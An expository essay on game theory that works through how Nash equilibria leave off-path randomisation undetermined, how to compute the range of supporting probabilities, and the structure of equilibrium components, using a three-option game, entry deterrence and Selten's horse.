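# Randomising at unreached nodes: the freedom a Nash equilibrium leaves, and what refinements do to it

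## Game trees, equilibrium and the choices nobody gets to make

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. Its central concept, the Nash equilibrium, is a set of plans, one for each player, in which no player could gain by changing only their own plan. When players move in turn, an equilibrium often includes plans for choices that nobody ever gets to make. For example, a firm may stay out of a market because it expects the incumbent to start a price war. The price war then never happens, so planning it doesn't reduce the incumbent's profit. The incumbent could instead plan to fight with some probability and give way otherwise. The other firm's decision to stay out depends on that probability, but as long as it stays out, the incumbent earns the same whatever the probability is.

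A small two-player game contains the whole difficulty. The economist James Miller posed it as a puzzle and argued that it has no solution. The standard definitions do apply to it, though, and the game is simple enough to introduce them one at a time.

### The three-option game

Player 1 picks A, B or C. Picking A ends the game. If player 1 picks B or C, player 2 learns only that the choice was not A, then picks X or Y, and the game ends. The players meet once, cannot communicate, and both know all the rules and payoffs.

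Game theorists draw such a game as a tree. At its root is a decision node, a point where a player has to move, and this one belongs to player 1. Three branches leave it. Branch A runs straight to a terminal node, where the game is over. Branches B and C each run to another decision node, and both of these belong to player 2. From each of them a branch X and a branch Y lead to terminal nodes, which makes five possible endings in all. Every ending carries a pair of payoffs, with player 1's first:

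- A: 3, 0
- B, then X: 2, 0
- B, then Y: 2, 2
- C, then X: 0, 1
- C, then Y: 6, 0

A payoff is a number that represents how much a player values an ending of the game. Payoffs also account for the player's attitude to risk, so when outcomes are uncertain, the player prefers the option with the higher average payoff.

A dashed line usually joins player 2's two nodes to mark them as one information set, a group of decision nodes that the player moving there cannot tell apart. According to the lecture notes *Extensive Games with Imperfect Information*, the same player must move at every node in the set, the same moves must be available at each, and no node may follow another on the same path. An information set may also contain a single node, as player 1's does here.

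Player 2 does better playing Y against B, which earns 2 instead of 0, and X against C, which earns 1 instead of 0. But both nodes are in the same information set, so player 2 cannot tell them apart and must make a single choice for both.

### Pure, mixed and behaviour strategies

A pure strategy specifies one move for each of a player's information sets. Player 1 has three pure strategies (A, B and C) and player 2 has two (X and Y). A player may also randomise. Nash (1950), in *Equilibrium Points in N-Person Games*, defined a mixed strategy as a probability distribution over a player's pure strategies. A behaviour strategy instead assigns probabilities to the available moves separately at each information set.

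In the three-option game the two notions coincide, since each player has only one information set. They would differ if player 1 had to move again, say between L and R after C and Y. Player 1 would then have six pure strategies, and a mixed strategy would assign a probability to each. A behaviour strategy would consist of one distribution over A, B and C and another, independent of the first, over L and R. The difference is usually harmless. Harold Kuhn's 1953 theorem, as Foo and Schipper state it, is that a game has perfect recall if and only if every mixed strategy has a behaviour strategy that reaches each node of the tree with the same probabilities. Perfect recall means that no player forgets anything they once knew or did. Behaviour strategies are convenient for games like this one because the problem concerns the probabilities at one information set.

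Write a, b and c for the probabilities that player 1 picks A, B and C, and x for the probability that player 2 would pick X. Each player's expected payoff is the average over the five endings, where the weight of an ending is the product of the probabilities along the path to it:

- Player 1: 3a + 2b + 6c(1 − x)
- Player 2: 2b(1 − x) + cx

For instance, if player 1 picks B a quarter of the time and C otherwise, and player 2 tosses a fair coin, player 1's expected payoff is 2.75 and player 2's is 0.625.

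The same information fits in a table, called the strategic or normal form of the game. It is as if both players handed complete written plans to a referee, who then played the game for them.

| | Player 2 plans X | Player 2 plans Y |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 plans A** | 3, 0 | 3, 0 |
| **Player 1 plans B** | 2, 0 | 2, 2 |
| **Player 1 plans C** | 0, 1 | 6, 0 |

The two entries in row A are identical because the referee never consults player 2's plan after A. In the tree, player 2 moves after learning that player 1 passed up A, while in the table player 2 chooses without knowing this. The difference does not matter for finding Nash equilibria. Player 2's choice has an effect only when player 1 has not picked A, so player 2 can settle it beforehand on that assumption. Game theorists disagree about whether the table captures everything else important about a game. Some hold that it does, but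 *Sequential Games* (2026), part of a textbook from Bocconi University, treats the table as an auxiliary tool for studying the tree.

### Why player 1 always picks A

A best response is a strategy that gives a player the highest expected payoff against the other player's strategy. If player 2 is certain to pick X, the three moves earn player 1 3, 2 and 0, so the best response is A. If player 2 is certain to pick Y, they earn 3, 2 and 6, so the best response is C. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies, each of which is a best response to the other.

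Two steps show that player 1 picks A for certain in every Nash equilibrium of this game. First, A strictly dominates B, meaning it pays more whatever player 2 does (3 against 2 in either column). No strategy that gives B any probability is a best response, because player 1 would gain by moving that probability to A, so b = 0.

Now suppose that player 1 picks C with some positive probability c. Since player 1 never picks B, player 2 moves only after C. Player 2's expected payoff is then c from X and 0 from Y, so the only best response is to play X for certain. But if player 2 does that, player 1 gets 0 from C and 3 from A, so picking C with positive probability is not a best response. Hence c must also be 0, and player 1 must play A for certain. One such equilibrium is A together with X played for certain, because player 1 would lose by switching to B or C, and player 2 gets 0 whether they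 choose X or Y.

The outcome of a pair of strategies is the probability distribution over endings that it produces. All Nash equilibria of the three-option game therefore share one outcome, in which the game ends at once with payoffs 3 and 0. Both players would do better if player 1 picked C and player 2 picked X only a third of the time, which would give them average payoffs of 4 and 1/3. But if player 2 could count on C, player 2 would pick X every time, and player 1 would then do better with A.

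### What player 2 has at stake

The argument so far leaves x undetermined. Player 2's expected payoff is 2b + (c − 2b)x, where the factor in brackets measures how much player 2 gains or loses by making X more likely. When player 1 is certain to pick A, b and c are both zero, so the factor is zero and player 2's expected payoff is 0 for every x from 0 to 1. X, Y and all mixtures of the two are therefore best responses.

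Player 2 is indifferent between X and Y only because player 1's strategy reaches neither of player 2's nodes. At one node Y is better by 2 points, and at the other X is better by 1. If player 1 instead picks C one time in a thousand and A otherwise, player 2 again strictly prefers X, by an expected thousandth of a point.

The same thing happens in any game whose equilibrium leaves an information set unreached, or off-path, meaning that play reaches it with probability zero when everyone follows the equilibrium strategies. The probability of reaching it is the sum of the probabilities of the paths to its nodes, here b + c. Cao and Dang (2025) note in *A Characterization of Nash Equilibrium in Behavioral Strategies through Local Sequential Rationality* that when this sum is zero, Nash equilibrium puts no restriction on what the player would do there. *Some introductory notes on game theory*,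 the appendix to a book on nuclear deterrence, gives another example. The Soviet Union decides whether to challenge the status quo, and the United States would answer a challenge either with a massive nuclear attack, for a payoff of −10, or with submission, for −8. If the Soviet Union makes no challenge, the United States gets 0 under either plan. Both plans are therefore best replies, even though the United States would do worse by attacking than by submitting if a challenge came.

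An ordinary mixed equilibrium leaves much less freedom. If we remove option A from the three-option game, player 1 has to pick B or C and player 2 always gets to move. No pair of pure strategies is then an equilibrium, because in each of the four remaining cells one player would want to switch. Both players must mix, and a player will mix two moves only if they earn the same, so each player's probabilities must make the other indifferent. Player 1 is indifferent when 2 = 6(1 − x), so x is exactly two thirds. Player 2 is indifferent when c = 2b, so player 1 picks B a third of the time and C two thirds of the time.

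When A is available again, neither equation has to hold. Player 1 no longer mixes B and C, so x only has to keep player 1 from leaving A, not make B and C equally attractive. C is worth 6(1 − x) to player 1, which is 0 if X is certain, 2 if x is two thirds, 4.5 if x is a quarter, and 6 if Y is certain. Player 1 therefore prefers the sure 3 from A to C when x is above one half, and prefers C when x is below it. Player 1 is the on-path player here, the one whose equilibrium choice keeps play away from the unreached information set. The value of x matters to player 1 because it determines whether leaving A is worthwhile, but while player 1 chooses A, it does not affect the payoff of player 2, who controls it.

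### Why a plan covers moves that never come

Player 2 still has a strategy when player 1 picks A, so the entry should not be left blank. *Sequential Games* formally defines a strategy as a set of instructions, one for every point at which the player might have to move, including points that the player's own earlier moves rule out. Everyday plans are less complete, since someone who has decided to stay at home does not also plan the journey.

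Some of those instructions are unnecessary. The textbook illustrates this with a game in which a referee puts dollars on a table one at a time, and two players take turns either taking the money, which ends the game, or leaving it. A player who takes the first dollar will never face the third, so two strategies that both begin with "take" and differ only afterwards lead to the same outcome whatever the opponent does. Merging them into a single reduced strategy loses nothing needed to find the Nash equilibria.

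This procedure does not remove player 2's choice in the three-option game. Player 2 does not move because player 1 chooses A, not because of anything in player 2's own plan. X and Y lead to different endings if player 1 picks B or C, so they remain separate columns of the table. Player 2's strategy is also needed to check that A is a best response, because the check compares 3 with the payoff from C. That comparison requires a value for x, even though play never reaches player 2's move.

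The meaning of x then remains open to argument. Rubinstein (1991), in *Comments on the Interpretation of Game Theory*, argued that the usual reading of a strategy as a plan of action does not match how game theorists use the term. In his view, an equilibrium strategy describes both the plan and the considerations that make it optimal. On this reading, a probability at an unreached information set may explain why another player's choice makes sense, and need not mean that anyone intends to toss a coin.

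Some unreached choices look much less believable than others. In the textbook's version of the market-entry game, a firm that stays out gets 0 and leaves the incumbent with 2. If the firm enters and the incumbent fights, the firm gets −1 and the incumbent gets 0; if the incumbent gives way, each gets 1. Staying out is a Nash equilibrium when the incumbent would fight with a probability above one half, so there is a continuum of such equilibria. But once the firm has entered, the incumbent earns 1 by giving way and 0 by fighting, and the textbook accepts only entry followed by the incumbent giving way as a reasonable solution.

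The answer is less clear in the three-option game, because player 2's best choice would depend on whether player 1 had picked B or C, and an equilibrium in which player 1 always picks A gives both probability zero. We can calculate which values of x are compatible with player 1 choosing A. It is harder to decide whether there are good grounds for excluding some of those values, because that depends on what player 2 should conclude from a move that has probability zero in the equilibrium.

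## How to compute the range of supporting probabilities

The player at an unreached information set is indifferent between all mixtures there, so any limits on the probabilities come from the players who could bring play to that set and must prefer not to. To find these limits, we list their deviations that would reach the set and write one inequality for each.

### The general inequality

Take an equilibrium outcome and an information set that it leaves unreached. Write V for the on-path player's equilibrium payoff and q for the mixture at the unreached set. Then:

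1. List every deviation by the on-path player that would bring play to the unreached set.
2. Write the expected payoff of each deviation d as a function of q, holding everyone else's strategy fixed. Call it U(d, q).
3. Keep the values of q for which U(d, q) ≤ V holds for every deviation on the list.

These values form the supporting range. *Game Theory Explorer* (Savani and von Stengel, 2014), which describes software that finds all equilibria of two-player games, gives the same condition, that a random choice at an unreached node must not change the other player's preference. *Robust Equilibria in Generic Extensive-Form Games* (Pahl and Pimienta, 2025) uses the same inequality to define the "supporting polytope" (a polytope is a shape with flat sides). The sides are flat because U(d, q) is linear in q in the two-player games the paper studies. With more players, U(d, q) can contain products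 of probabilities, so the boundary may curve.

Deviations that never lead to the unreached set have payoffs that do not depend on q, so they can rule out the equilibrium altogether but cannot narrow the range. Mixtures of deviations need no separate check, because a mixture's payoff is an average of the payoffs of the deviations in it. If no single deviation gives more than V, no mixture does.

If several players are on the equilibrium path, we also need to know which of them can reach the unreached set alone. For each player and node, Cao and Dang take the product of the probabilities of all moves on the path to that node, leaving out the player's own moves. A player can reach the set alone if this product is positive for at least one node in it. Otherwise, the player contributes no inequality.

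Each deviation on the list has to be a complete plan, because a player may need to change two moves at once to gain anything, as in Pahl and Pimienta's introductory example. Player 1 first chooses between Out and In, and Out gives both players a payoff of 2. After In, player 1 picks L or R and player 2 simultaneously picks l or r. L with l gives player 1 a payoff of 3 and player 2 a payoff of 1, R with r gives them 1 and 3 respectively, and the other two combinations give both players zero.

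Suppose player 1 plans Out, and R after In, while player 2 plans l. If player 1 changes only the first move, the payoff falls from 2 to 0. If player 1 changes only the second, the payoff stays at 2, because play never reaches that move. But changing both, to In followed by L, raises the payoff to 3, so this is not a Nash equilibrium. Cao and Dang also warn that strategies that no player can improve at one information set at a time may still not be a Nash equilibrium.

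To find the range, we check player 1's complete plans that start with In. Let q be the probability of r. In followed by L gives player 1 a payoff of 3(1 − q), and In followed by R gives q. Neither payoff may exceed 2. This always holds for R, and for L it requires q ≥ 1/3, the bound Pahl and Pimienta report. Player 1's own choice between L and R is also unreached, but player 2 cannot bring play there while player 1 stays out, so player 1 may plan any mixture of L and R.

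### How likely a threat has to be

In the simplest application, a firm decides whether to enter a market. Staying out pays it 0. Entering pays it 2 if the incumbent accommodates it and −1 if the incumbent fights. Let f be the probability of a fight. Entry has an expected payoff of 2(1 − f) − f = 2 − 3f, and the firm stays out only if this is at most 0. The incumbent must therefore fight with probability at least 2/3 to keep the firm out.

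The general formula follows in the same way. Let D, O and F be the entrant's payoffs from accommodation, staying out and a fight, with D > O > F. The condition is

(1 − f)D + fF ≤ O,

which rearranges to

f ≥ (D − O)/(D − F).

The numerator is the entrant's gain from entering if the incumbent gives way. The denominator is how much the entrant loses if the incumbent fights instead of giving way. Fighting must be likely enough for the expected loss from it to cancel the gain.

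The formula works for any game in which a player chooses between a sure payoff and a move that another player can reward or punish. Rasmusen (2005), in *Dynamic Games with Symmetric Information*, gives an entry game with larger stakes, in which the entrant gets 40 if the firms collude and −10 if they fight. In Savani and von Stengel's "threat game", player 1 can take a sure 1 or make a move that pays 2 or 0, depending on player 2's reply.

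| Game | D | O | F | Lowest probability of the threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry game above | 2 | 0 | −1 | 2/3 |
| Entry game from the Bocconi textbook | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1/2 |
| Rasmusen's entry game | 40 | 0 | −10 | 4/5 |
| Savani and von Stengel's threat game | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |

The formula does not include the incumbent's payoffs. Rasmusen's incumbent earns 300 without entry, 50 from collusion and 0 from a fight, but lowering the payoff from a fight to −1,000 would leave the threshold at 4/5. Refinements of Nash equilibrium address the separate question of whether the threat to fight is credible.

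The threshold does depend on the entrant's payoffs. In our entry game, if the entrant's payoff from a fight is −10 instead of −1, a probability of 1/6 is enough, and if it is −100, 1/51 is enough. However severe the fight, the threshold stays above zero as long as the entrant gets more from accommodated entry than from staying out. If accommodated entry is worth 5 instead of 2, the threshold rises to 5/6. If staying out is worth 1 instead of 0, the threshold falls to 1/3.

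A threat also deters less if the incumbent may fail to notice the entry. Suppose it notices with probability n, and an unnoticed entrant earns 2. Entry then has an expected payoff of 2 − 3nf, so f must be at least 2/(3n) to keep the firm out. At n = 0.8 the incumbent has to fight with probability 5/6, and at n = 2/3 it has to fight for certain. If n is below 2/3, even certain retaliation is not enough, so the supporting range is empty and no equilibrium exists in which the firm stays out.

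### The three-option game

In the three-option game, V is 3, and both B and C lead to player 2's information set. The inequality for B, 2 ≤ 3, holds for every x. The inequality for C, 6(1 − x) ≤ 3, gives x ≥ 1/2, so the supporting range is [1/2, 1]. This range includes 2/3, the probability player 2 would need without A, but every value in the range satisfies the definition of Nash equilibrium equally well.

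If A yielded V instead of 3, the condition on C would be x ≥ 1 − V/6. Player 2 would have to pick X at least two thirds of the time if V = 2 and at least a quarter of the time if V = 4.5. If V were 6 or more, any mixture would support A. If V were below 2, the inequality for B would fail because B yields 2 against every response, so no mixture could support A.

### One game with two unreached nodes

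Both V and the unreached set depend on the equilibrium outcome we start from, so one game can have several supporting ranges. Savani and von Stengel illustrate this with a game by the economist Kyle Bagwell. Player 1 picks T or B, and player 2 sees the choice before replying. After T, player 2 can choose l, with payoffs (5, 2), or r, with payoffs (3, 1). After B, player 2 can choose a, with payoffs (6, 3), or b, with payoffs (4, 4). Player 1's payoff is listed first in each pair.

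In one equilibrium outcome, player 1 picks B and player 2 replies b, so player 1's payoff V is 4. The node after T is unreached. If player 2 would pick r there with probability q, player 1's expected payoff from T is 5 − 2q. This can't exceed 4, so q must be at least 1/2.

In the other outcome, player 1 picks T and player 2 replies l. V is 5, and the unreached node follows B. If player 2 would pick a there with probability q, B is worth 4 + 2q to player 1, so q must be at most 1/2. The bound is an upper one this time because a raises player 1's payoff from deviating, whereas r lowers it.

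### When only a mixture will do

Each range so far has included a pure response, such as fighting for certain or always picking X. In an invented variant of the three-option game, the range includes no pure response. A still ends the game and gives player 1 a payoff of 3. B gives player 1 5 if player 2 picks X and 0 if player 2 picks Y, while C gives 0 against X and 5 against Y. Player 2's payoffs can be anything, as long as player 2 still gets the same amount whenever player 1 picks A.

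With x as the probability of X, the two conditions are

5x ≤ 3 and 5(1 − x) ≤ 3.

Player 1 therefore has no reason to switch to B if x is at most 3/5, and no reason to switch to C if x is at least 2/5, so the range is [2/5, 3/5]. If player 2 were certain to pick X, player 1 would switch to B and get 5, and if player 2 were certain to pick Y, player 1 would switch to C. A is part of an equilibrium only if player 2 would randomise within this fairly narrow range, although player 2 never moves and has nothing to gain by staying within it.

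When A's payoff V is between 2.5 and 5, the range runs from 1 − V/5 to V/5, so it widens at both ends as V rises. It covers all mixtures at V = 5, contains only x = 1/2 at V = 2.5, and is empty below that. Player 1 can get 2.5 on average, whatever player 2 does, by tossing a fair coin between B and C. If V is below 2.5, the coin toss strictly dominates A, so no threat can make A a best response.

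A single-point range, as at V = 2.5, is a coincidence of the payoffs. Pahl and Pimienta point out that for almost all payoffs in a two-player game tree, some mixture makes every deviation strictly worse than the equilibrium. Any mixture close enough to that one also supports the equilibrium, so the range includes all of these nearby mixtures.

### When there is no bound

Every mixture is compatible with the equilibrium if the on-path choice beats every deviation, whatever the response. If C gave player 1 at most 3 instead of 6 in the three-option game, player 1 would have no reason to leave A even if player 2 were certain to pick Y. Likewise, a firm that gets more from staying out than from peaceful entry needs no threat to keep it out. Player 1's decision does not depend on player 2's move in such cases, though the move could still matter a great deal to player 2 if the node were reached.

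There is also no bound when two players would have to deviate together to reach the set. Suppose players 1 and 2 vote at the same time on whether to open a box. If either votes no, the box stays shut and both get 1. If both vote yes, player 3 decides whether they get 100 each or nothing, and player 3's payoff depends only on that decision. When both vote no, neither can open the box alone, so each vote is a best response to the other even if player 3 would certainly give them the 100. Nash equilibrium requires only that no player can gain by deviating alone, so player 3's generous response doesn't break the equilibrium.

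Cao and Dang's product shows this. Even without player 1's moves, the path to player 3's node includes player 2's yes vote, which has probability zero. The same is true with players 1 and 2 swapped. If player 2 instead votes yes, player 1 can open the box alone, and voting no is a best response for player 1 only if player 3 would pay out with probability at most 1/100.

### Selten's horse

With three players, two may each be able to reach the same unreached set by deviating alone. The standard example is Selten's horse, named for the shape of its game tree. It comes from Reinhard Selten's working paper *Reexamination of the perfectness concept for equilibrium points in extensive games* (1974), which concerned behaviour at the unreached parts of a game.

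Player 1 moves first and picks L or R. L takes play directly to player 3. R takes it to player 2, who can end the game with R or pass the move to player 3 with L. Player 3 then picks L or R without knowing which route play took. As Graham (2011) notes in *Assessment Equilibria*, player 3 is the only player whose information set holds more than one node. The payoffs, in the order of the players, are:

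- Player 1 picks L, player 3 picks L: 0, 0, 0
- Player 1 picks L, player 3 picks R: 3, 2, 2
- Player 1 picks R, player 2 picks R: 1, 1, 1
- Player 1 picks R, player 2 picks L, player 3 picks L: 0, 0, 1
- Player 1 picks R, player 2 picks L, player 3 picks R: 4, 4, 0

Players 1, 2 and 3 pick R with probabilities p1, p2 and p3. In *Taming Selten's horse with impulse response*, Neugebauer, Sadrieh and Selten list two families of equilibria, both of which follow from the general inequality.

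In one family, players 1 and 2 both pick R for certain. Everyone gets 1 and player 3 never moves. Player 1 could bring play to player 3 by picking L, which would pay 3p3, so player 1 stays with R if p3 ≤ 1/3. Player 2 could do the same by picking L, which would pay 4p3, so player 2 stays with R if p3 ≤ 1/4. Both conditions must hold, and player 2's is the tighter. The family is therefore

p1 = 1, p2 = 1, p3 ≤ 1/4.

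If p3 were 0.3, player 1 would still prefer R, because L would give only 0.9. But player 2 would get 1.2 from L and would switch to it, so the strategies would not be an equilibrium.

In the other family, player 1 picks L and player 3 picks R, which pays 3, 2 and 2. Player 3 moves in this equilibrium and has a strict preference, since L would pay 0 instead of 2. The unreached node is now player 2's, and only player 1 can bring play to it. If player 1 switched to R, player 2 would end the game with probability p2, for a payoff of 1, and otherwise pass the move to player 3, for a payoff of 4. Player 1's condition is

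p2 + 4(1 − p2) ≤ 3,

or p2 ≥ 1/3. The family is therefore

p1 = 0, p2 ≥ 1/3, p3 = 1.

The game has no other equilibria. If player 1 never picks R, player 3 must respond to L with R, which leads to the family just described. So suppose that player 1 picks R with positive probability. Player 2 then compares 1 from R with 4p3 from L, and the result depends on p3:

- If p3 is above 1/4, player 2 picks L. Player 1 then gets 4p3 from R and 3p3 from L, so player 1 picks R for certain. Player 3 moves only after player 2's L, where L pays 1 and R pays 0. Player 3 would therefore never pick R, which contradicts p3 being above 1/4.
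- If p3 is below 1/4, player 2 picks R. Player 1 gets 1 from R and less than 3/4 from L, so player 1 picks R for certain and player 3 never moves.
- If p3 is exactly 1/4, player 1 gets 1 from R whatever player 2 does, and 3/4 from L, so again player 1 picks R for certain. Player 2 is indifferent. But if player 2 gave L any probability, player 3 would get to move and would strictly prefer L, so p3 would be 0. Player 2 must pick R for certain.

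Changing the payoffs can change which player's condition sets the bound on p3. If the last ending in the list gave player 2 a payoff of 2 instead of 4, player 2's condition would loosen to p3 ≤ 1/2, so player 1's limit of 1/3 would apply. The condition p2 ≥ 1/3 would not change, because it doesn't depend on player 2's payoffs. If the last ending instead gave player 1 a payoff of 5 rather than 4, player 2 would have to pick R at least half the time to keep player 1 on L, but the limit on p3 would stay at 1/4.

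### At the edge of the range

At an endpoint, the on-path player gets as much from some deviation as from the equilibrium choice. The endpoint still belongs to the range, because a best response only has to be as good as the alternatives. When x is 1/2 in the three-option game, A and C both give player 1 a payoff of 3, so A is still a best response.

Despite that indifference, player 1 cannot play C with positive probability in equilibrium, because player 2 would then strictly prefer X and x = 1/2 would no longer be a best response. Similarly, in the entry game, the firm is indifferent about entering when the incumbent fights with probability 2/3. But if the firm entered with any positive probability, the incumbent would do better by accommodating, so fighting with probability 2/3 would no longer be a best response. At such an endpoint, the on-path player has two pure best responses, but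 only one of them is part of an equilibrium.

The response at the endpoint can also be the one the other player prefers. In Rasmusen's Tremble Game, Smith chooses Out or In, and Jones replies to In with Up or Down. Smith gets the same from Out as from In followed by Up, and less from In followed by Down. Jones prefers Up. In the threshold formula, D equals O, so the threshold is zero and every mixture by Jones supports Out. If Jones is certain to pick Up, Smith can also choose In with any probability, and Jones has no reason to change the plan. From that endpoint, Smith can therefore move to a different outcome without leaving the set of equilibria.

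Bagwell's game shows how much this freedom depends on an information set having a probability of exactly zero. Savani and von Stengel analyse a version in which player 2 misreads player 1's choice one time in a hundred. Both of player 2's information sets then have positive probability whatever player 1 does, and only three equilibria remain. In one, player 1 picks T 99 per cent of the time, and player 2 always replies l after seeing T. When player 2 sees B, it is equally likely to be a real B or a misread T, so player 2 is indifferent between a and b.

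Player 1 now uses both T and B, so player 2's mixture has to keep player 1 indifferent between them. This requires player 2 to pick a with probability 24/49, or about 0.49. Only one equilibrium has player 1 usually picking T, and it allows only this probability, whereas any probability from 0 to 1/2 would have supported T without the errors.

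## One outcome, many equilibria: the shape of the equilibrium set

The three-option game has infinitely many Nash equilibria but only one outcome. Player 1 picks A in all of them, and they differ only in x, which can be anything from 1/2 to 1. The set of equilibria is connected, because we can move from any equilibrium to any other by changing x gradually, and every point on the way is also an equilibrium. A connected set of equilibria that is not part of a larger one is called a component. This game has a single component, which is a line segment.

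The equilibrium set of Selten's horse has two connected components, one for each family of equilibria. No path of equilibria joins them, because p3 is at most 1/4 in one family and 1 in the other, and the game has no equilibrium with p3 in between.

### Why the equilibria are connected

Take two equilibria of a two-player game that differ only in the off-path player's mixture, which is q in one and q′ in the other. Both have the same outcome, so the on-path player gets V in each, and no deviation d pays more than V against either mixture. Now suppose the off-path player uses q with probability t and q′ otherwise. The deviation then pays

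tU(d, q) + (1 − t)U(d, q′),

which is an average of two numbers that are at most V. The blend therefore supports the outcome as well, and the whole straight line between the two equilibria consists of equilibria.

The supporting range is an interval when there are two replies at the unreached information set, and a polygon when there are three. Suppose player 1 can take a sure payoff of 2 or make a move to which player 2 has three replies, X, Y and Z, worth 6, 3 and 0 to player 1. If player 2 would pick X with probability x and Y with probability y, player 1 takes the sure payoff as long as 6x + 3y ≤ 2. The mixtures of the three replies form a triangle with one reply at each corner. Those that satisfy the condition form a smaller triangle, whose corners are Z for certain, X with probability 1/3 and Z with probability 2/3, and Y with probability 2/3 and Z with probability 1/3. This smaller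 triangle is an example of Pahl and Pimienta's supporting polytope. With more replies, the polytope has more dimensions, but its sides are still flat.

### The outside-option game

Pahl and Pimienta's introductory game, in which player 1 takes a sure payoff or enters a simultaneous game with player 2, has a component with two dimensions. Its table is:

| | Player 2 plans l | Player 2 plans r |
|---|---|---|
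| **Out** | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| **In, then L** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **In, then R** | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |

Let q again be the probability of r, and let p be the probability that player 1 would pick L after In. Player 1 can choose Out in equilibrium only if q is at least 1/3, but p can take any value, so the equilibria with Out fill a rectangle. The plans for play after In form an equilibrium of the simultaneous game at some points of the rectangle, but not at most of them.

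The equilibria form a rectangle because each player's conditions involve only the other player's strategy. Player 1's incentive to stay out depends on q, not on p. With two players, this separation always holds for equilibria that share an outcome.

The game has one more equilibrium. If player 1 enters with positive probability, player 1 must then pick L, since R gives player 1 less than Out whatever player 2 does. Player 2's best reply is l. That makes L worth 3, so player 1 enters for certain. This equilibrium, with payoffs 3 and 1, is a component by itself, so the game has two equilibrium components and two equilibrium outcomes.

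### Curved boundaries and separate pieces

The sides of the polytope are flat in the off-path player's mixed strategy but may be curved in the behaviour strategy. Suppose that after a deviation player 2 moves twice in a row, continuing with probability s and then paying with probability t. The deviator gets 3 if player 2 does both and 0 otherwise, and the equilibrium payoff is 1. The deviation is unprofitable if 3st ≤ 1, and the boundary of this region is a curve in s and t. In the mixed strategy, the same condition is linear, since it requires only that the plan "continue, then pay" have probability at most 1/3.

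With three or more players, switching to mixed strategies no longer removes the curve. Suppose player 1 can take a sure 1 or let players 2 and 3 choose simultaneously whether to be generous, in which case player 1 gets 4 if both are and 0 otherwise. If players 2 and 3 would be generous with probabilities g and h, taking the sure 1 is optimal when 4gh ≤ 1. The pairs (1, 1/4) and (1/4, 1) both satisfy this condition, but their midpoint (5/8, 5/8) does not, since player 1 would expect about 1.56 from deviating. Players 2 and 3 randomise independently, so they cannot average two pairs of mixtures the way one player can average two plans.

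The range can even fall into separate pieces. Give player 1 a sure 1 and two possible deviations, D1 and D2. Players 2 and 3 learn only that player 1 deviated, and each then picks Up or Down. D1 pays player 1 5 if player 2 picks Up and player 3 picks Down, D2 pays 5 in the reverse case, and all other combinations pay 0. With g and h now standing for the two probabilities of Up, the conditions are

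5g(1 − h) ≤ 1 and 5(1 − g)h ≤ 1.

Both conditions hold when g and h are both 0 and when they are both 1. Any path between these two points crosses the line g + h = 1. On that line the two deviations yield 5g² and 5(1 − g)², and since g or 1 − g is at least 1/2, one of them yields at least 1.25. So no path of equilibria with this outcome joins the two points, and the equilibria that share the outcome fall into separate groups.

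### Finitely many outcomes

In any finite game tree with perfect recall, for almost all ways of assigning payoffs to the endings, the Nash equilibria produce only finitely many outcomes, and all the equilibria in a single component produce the same outcome.

The second part follows from the first. The probability of each ending is a product of move probabilities, so it changes continuously as we move through a component. If only finitely many outcomes are possible, the outcome could change only by a jump, which continuity rules out, so it is the same throughout the component.

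Counting equations helps explain the first part. A player who randomises at an information set that play reaches must be indifferent between the moves used there. With two such moves there is one free probability and one equation, and each further move adds one of each. A system with as many equations as unknowns usually has isolated solutions. The off-path probabilities do not enter these equations, because a move that the players use in equilibrium never leads to an unreached node. They appear only in inequalities, which leave them room to vary.

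The finiteness result for trees goes back to Kreps and Wilson's *Sequential Equilibria* (1982). Kohlberg and Mertens continued this line of work in *On the Strategic Stability of Equilibria* (1986), where they proposed that a theory should select sets of equilibria instead of single ones. According to Luo, Qian and Sun's *The algebraic geometry of perfect and sequential equilibrium* (2020), both papers relied on Sard's theorem, a result from differential topology that makes the "usually" in the counting argument precise. Govindan and Wilson's *Direct Proofs of Generic Finiteness of Nash Equilibrium Outcomes* (2001) gave short, elementary proofs for tables and for trees with perfect recall.

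Because of this theorem, a theory can predict the outcome without specifying every off-path probability. Govindan and Wilson (2025) explain in *Axiomatic Equilibrium Selection in Generic Extensive-Form Games* that a theory that selects connected sets of equilibria stays within a single component, so for almost all payoffs it selects a single outcome.

### What "almost all" excludes

The payoffs of the three-option game are ten numbers, two for each of its five endings, so they form a point in a ten-dimensional space. "Almost all" means all points outside some set of lower dimension, as a line has lower dimension than the page it is on. Ten numbers drawn at random from a continuous distribution have zero probability of landing in the excluded set. Games in that set may still have finitely many outcomes, but the theorem does not guarantee it. The three-option game itself has a tie, since player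 1 gets 2 from B after either reply, and it has only one outcome.

The payoffs have to be assigned to the endings of the tree rather than to the cells of the table. Almost all tables have only finitely many equilibria, which would leave no ranges to compute, but a table derived from a tree is rarely typical. In the three-option game, both cells in row A come from the same ending, so they are equal however we choose the ten payoffs. This equality leaves player 2 free to randomise.

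Rasmusen's Tremble Game is an exception. When Jones is certain to pick Up, Smith can enter with any probability, and each probability is a different outcome in the same component. A small change in Smith's payoff from Out removes this range of outcomes. If the payoff rises, Smith always stays out and Jones can plan any strategy. If it falls, the component splits in two. In one part Smith enters and Jones picks Up, and in the other Smith stays out because Jones would pick Down with high enough probability.

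Some ties are harder to remove. In a vote, each combination of ballots is a separate ending, but voters may care only about who wins. If we vary how much each voter likes each candidate, all endings with the same winner still have equal payoffs. The theorem for trees doesn't cover such games, because its "almost all" assumes that payoffs can vary separately at each ending. Govindan and McLennan (2001), in *On the Generic Finiteness of Equilibrium Outcome Distributions in Game Forms*, refuted the conjecture that the number of equilibrium outcomes is still finite for typical valuations of the possible results, in games with three or more players. *On the Generic Finiteness of Equilibrium Outcome Distributions in Bimatrix Game Forms* (2008) gives a two-player example in which the equilibria produce a continuum of outcomes for an open set of valuations. So, unlike in the Tremble Game, not every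 small change in the valuations restores finiteness.

### The index of a component

Each component has an index, a whole number that measures how well it withstands small changes in payoffs. The index comes from fixed-point theory, which studies the points that a function maps to themselves. Nash equilibria are the fixed points of suitable functions that adjust each player's strategy towards better replies.

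The idea is easiest to see with one variable, where the fixed points of a continuous function from [0, 1] to itself are the points at which its graph meets the diagonal. A crossing from above the diagonal to below counts as +1, and a crossing from below to above counts as −1. If the graph starts above the diagonal and ends below it, the total is always +1. A point where the graph touches the diagonal without crossing it counts as 0, because moving the graph slightly one way removes the point and moving it the other way turns it into two crossings with opposite signs.

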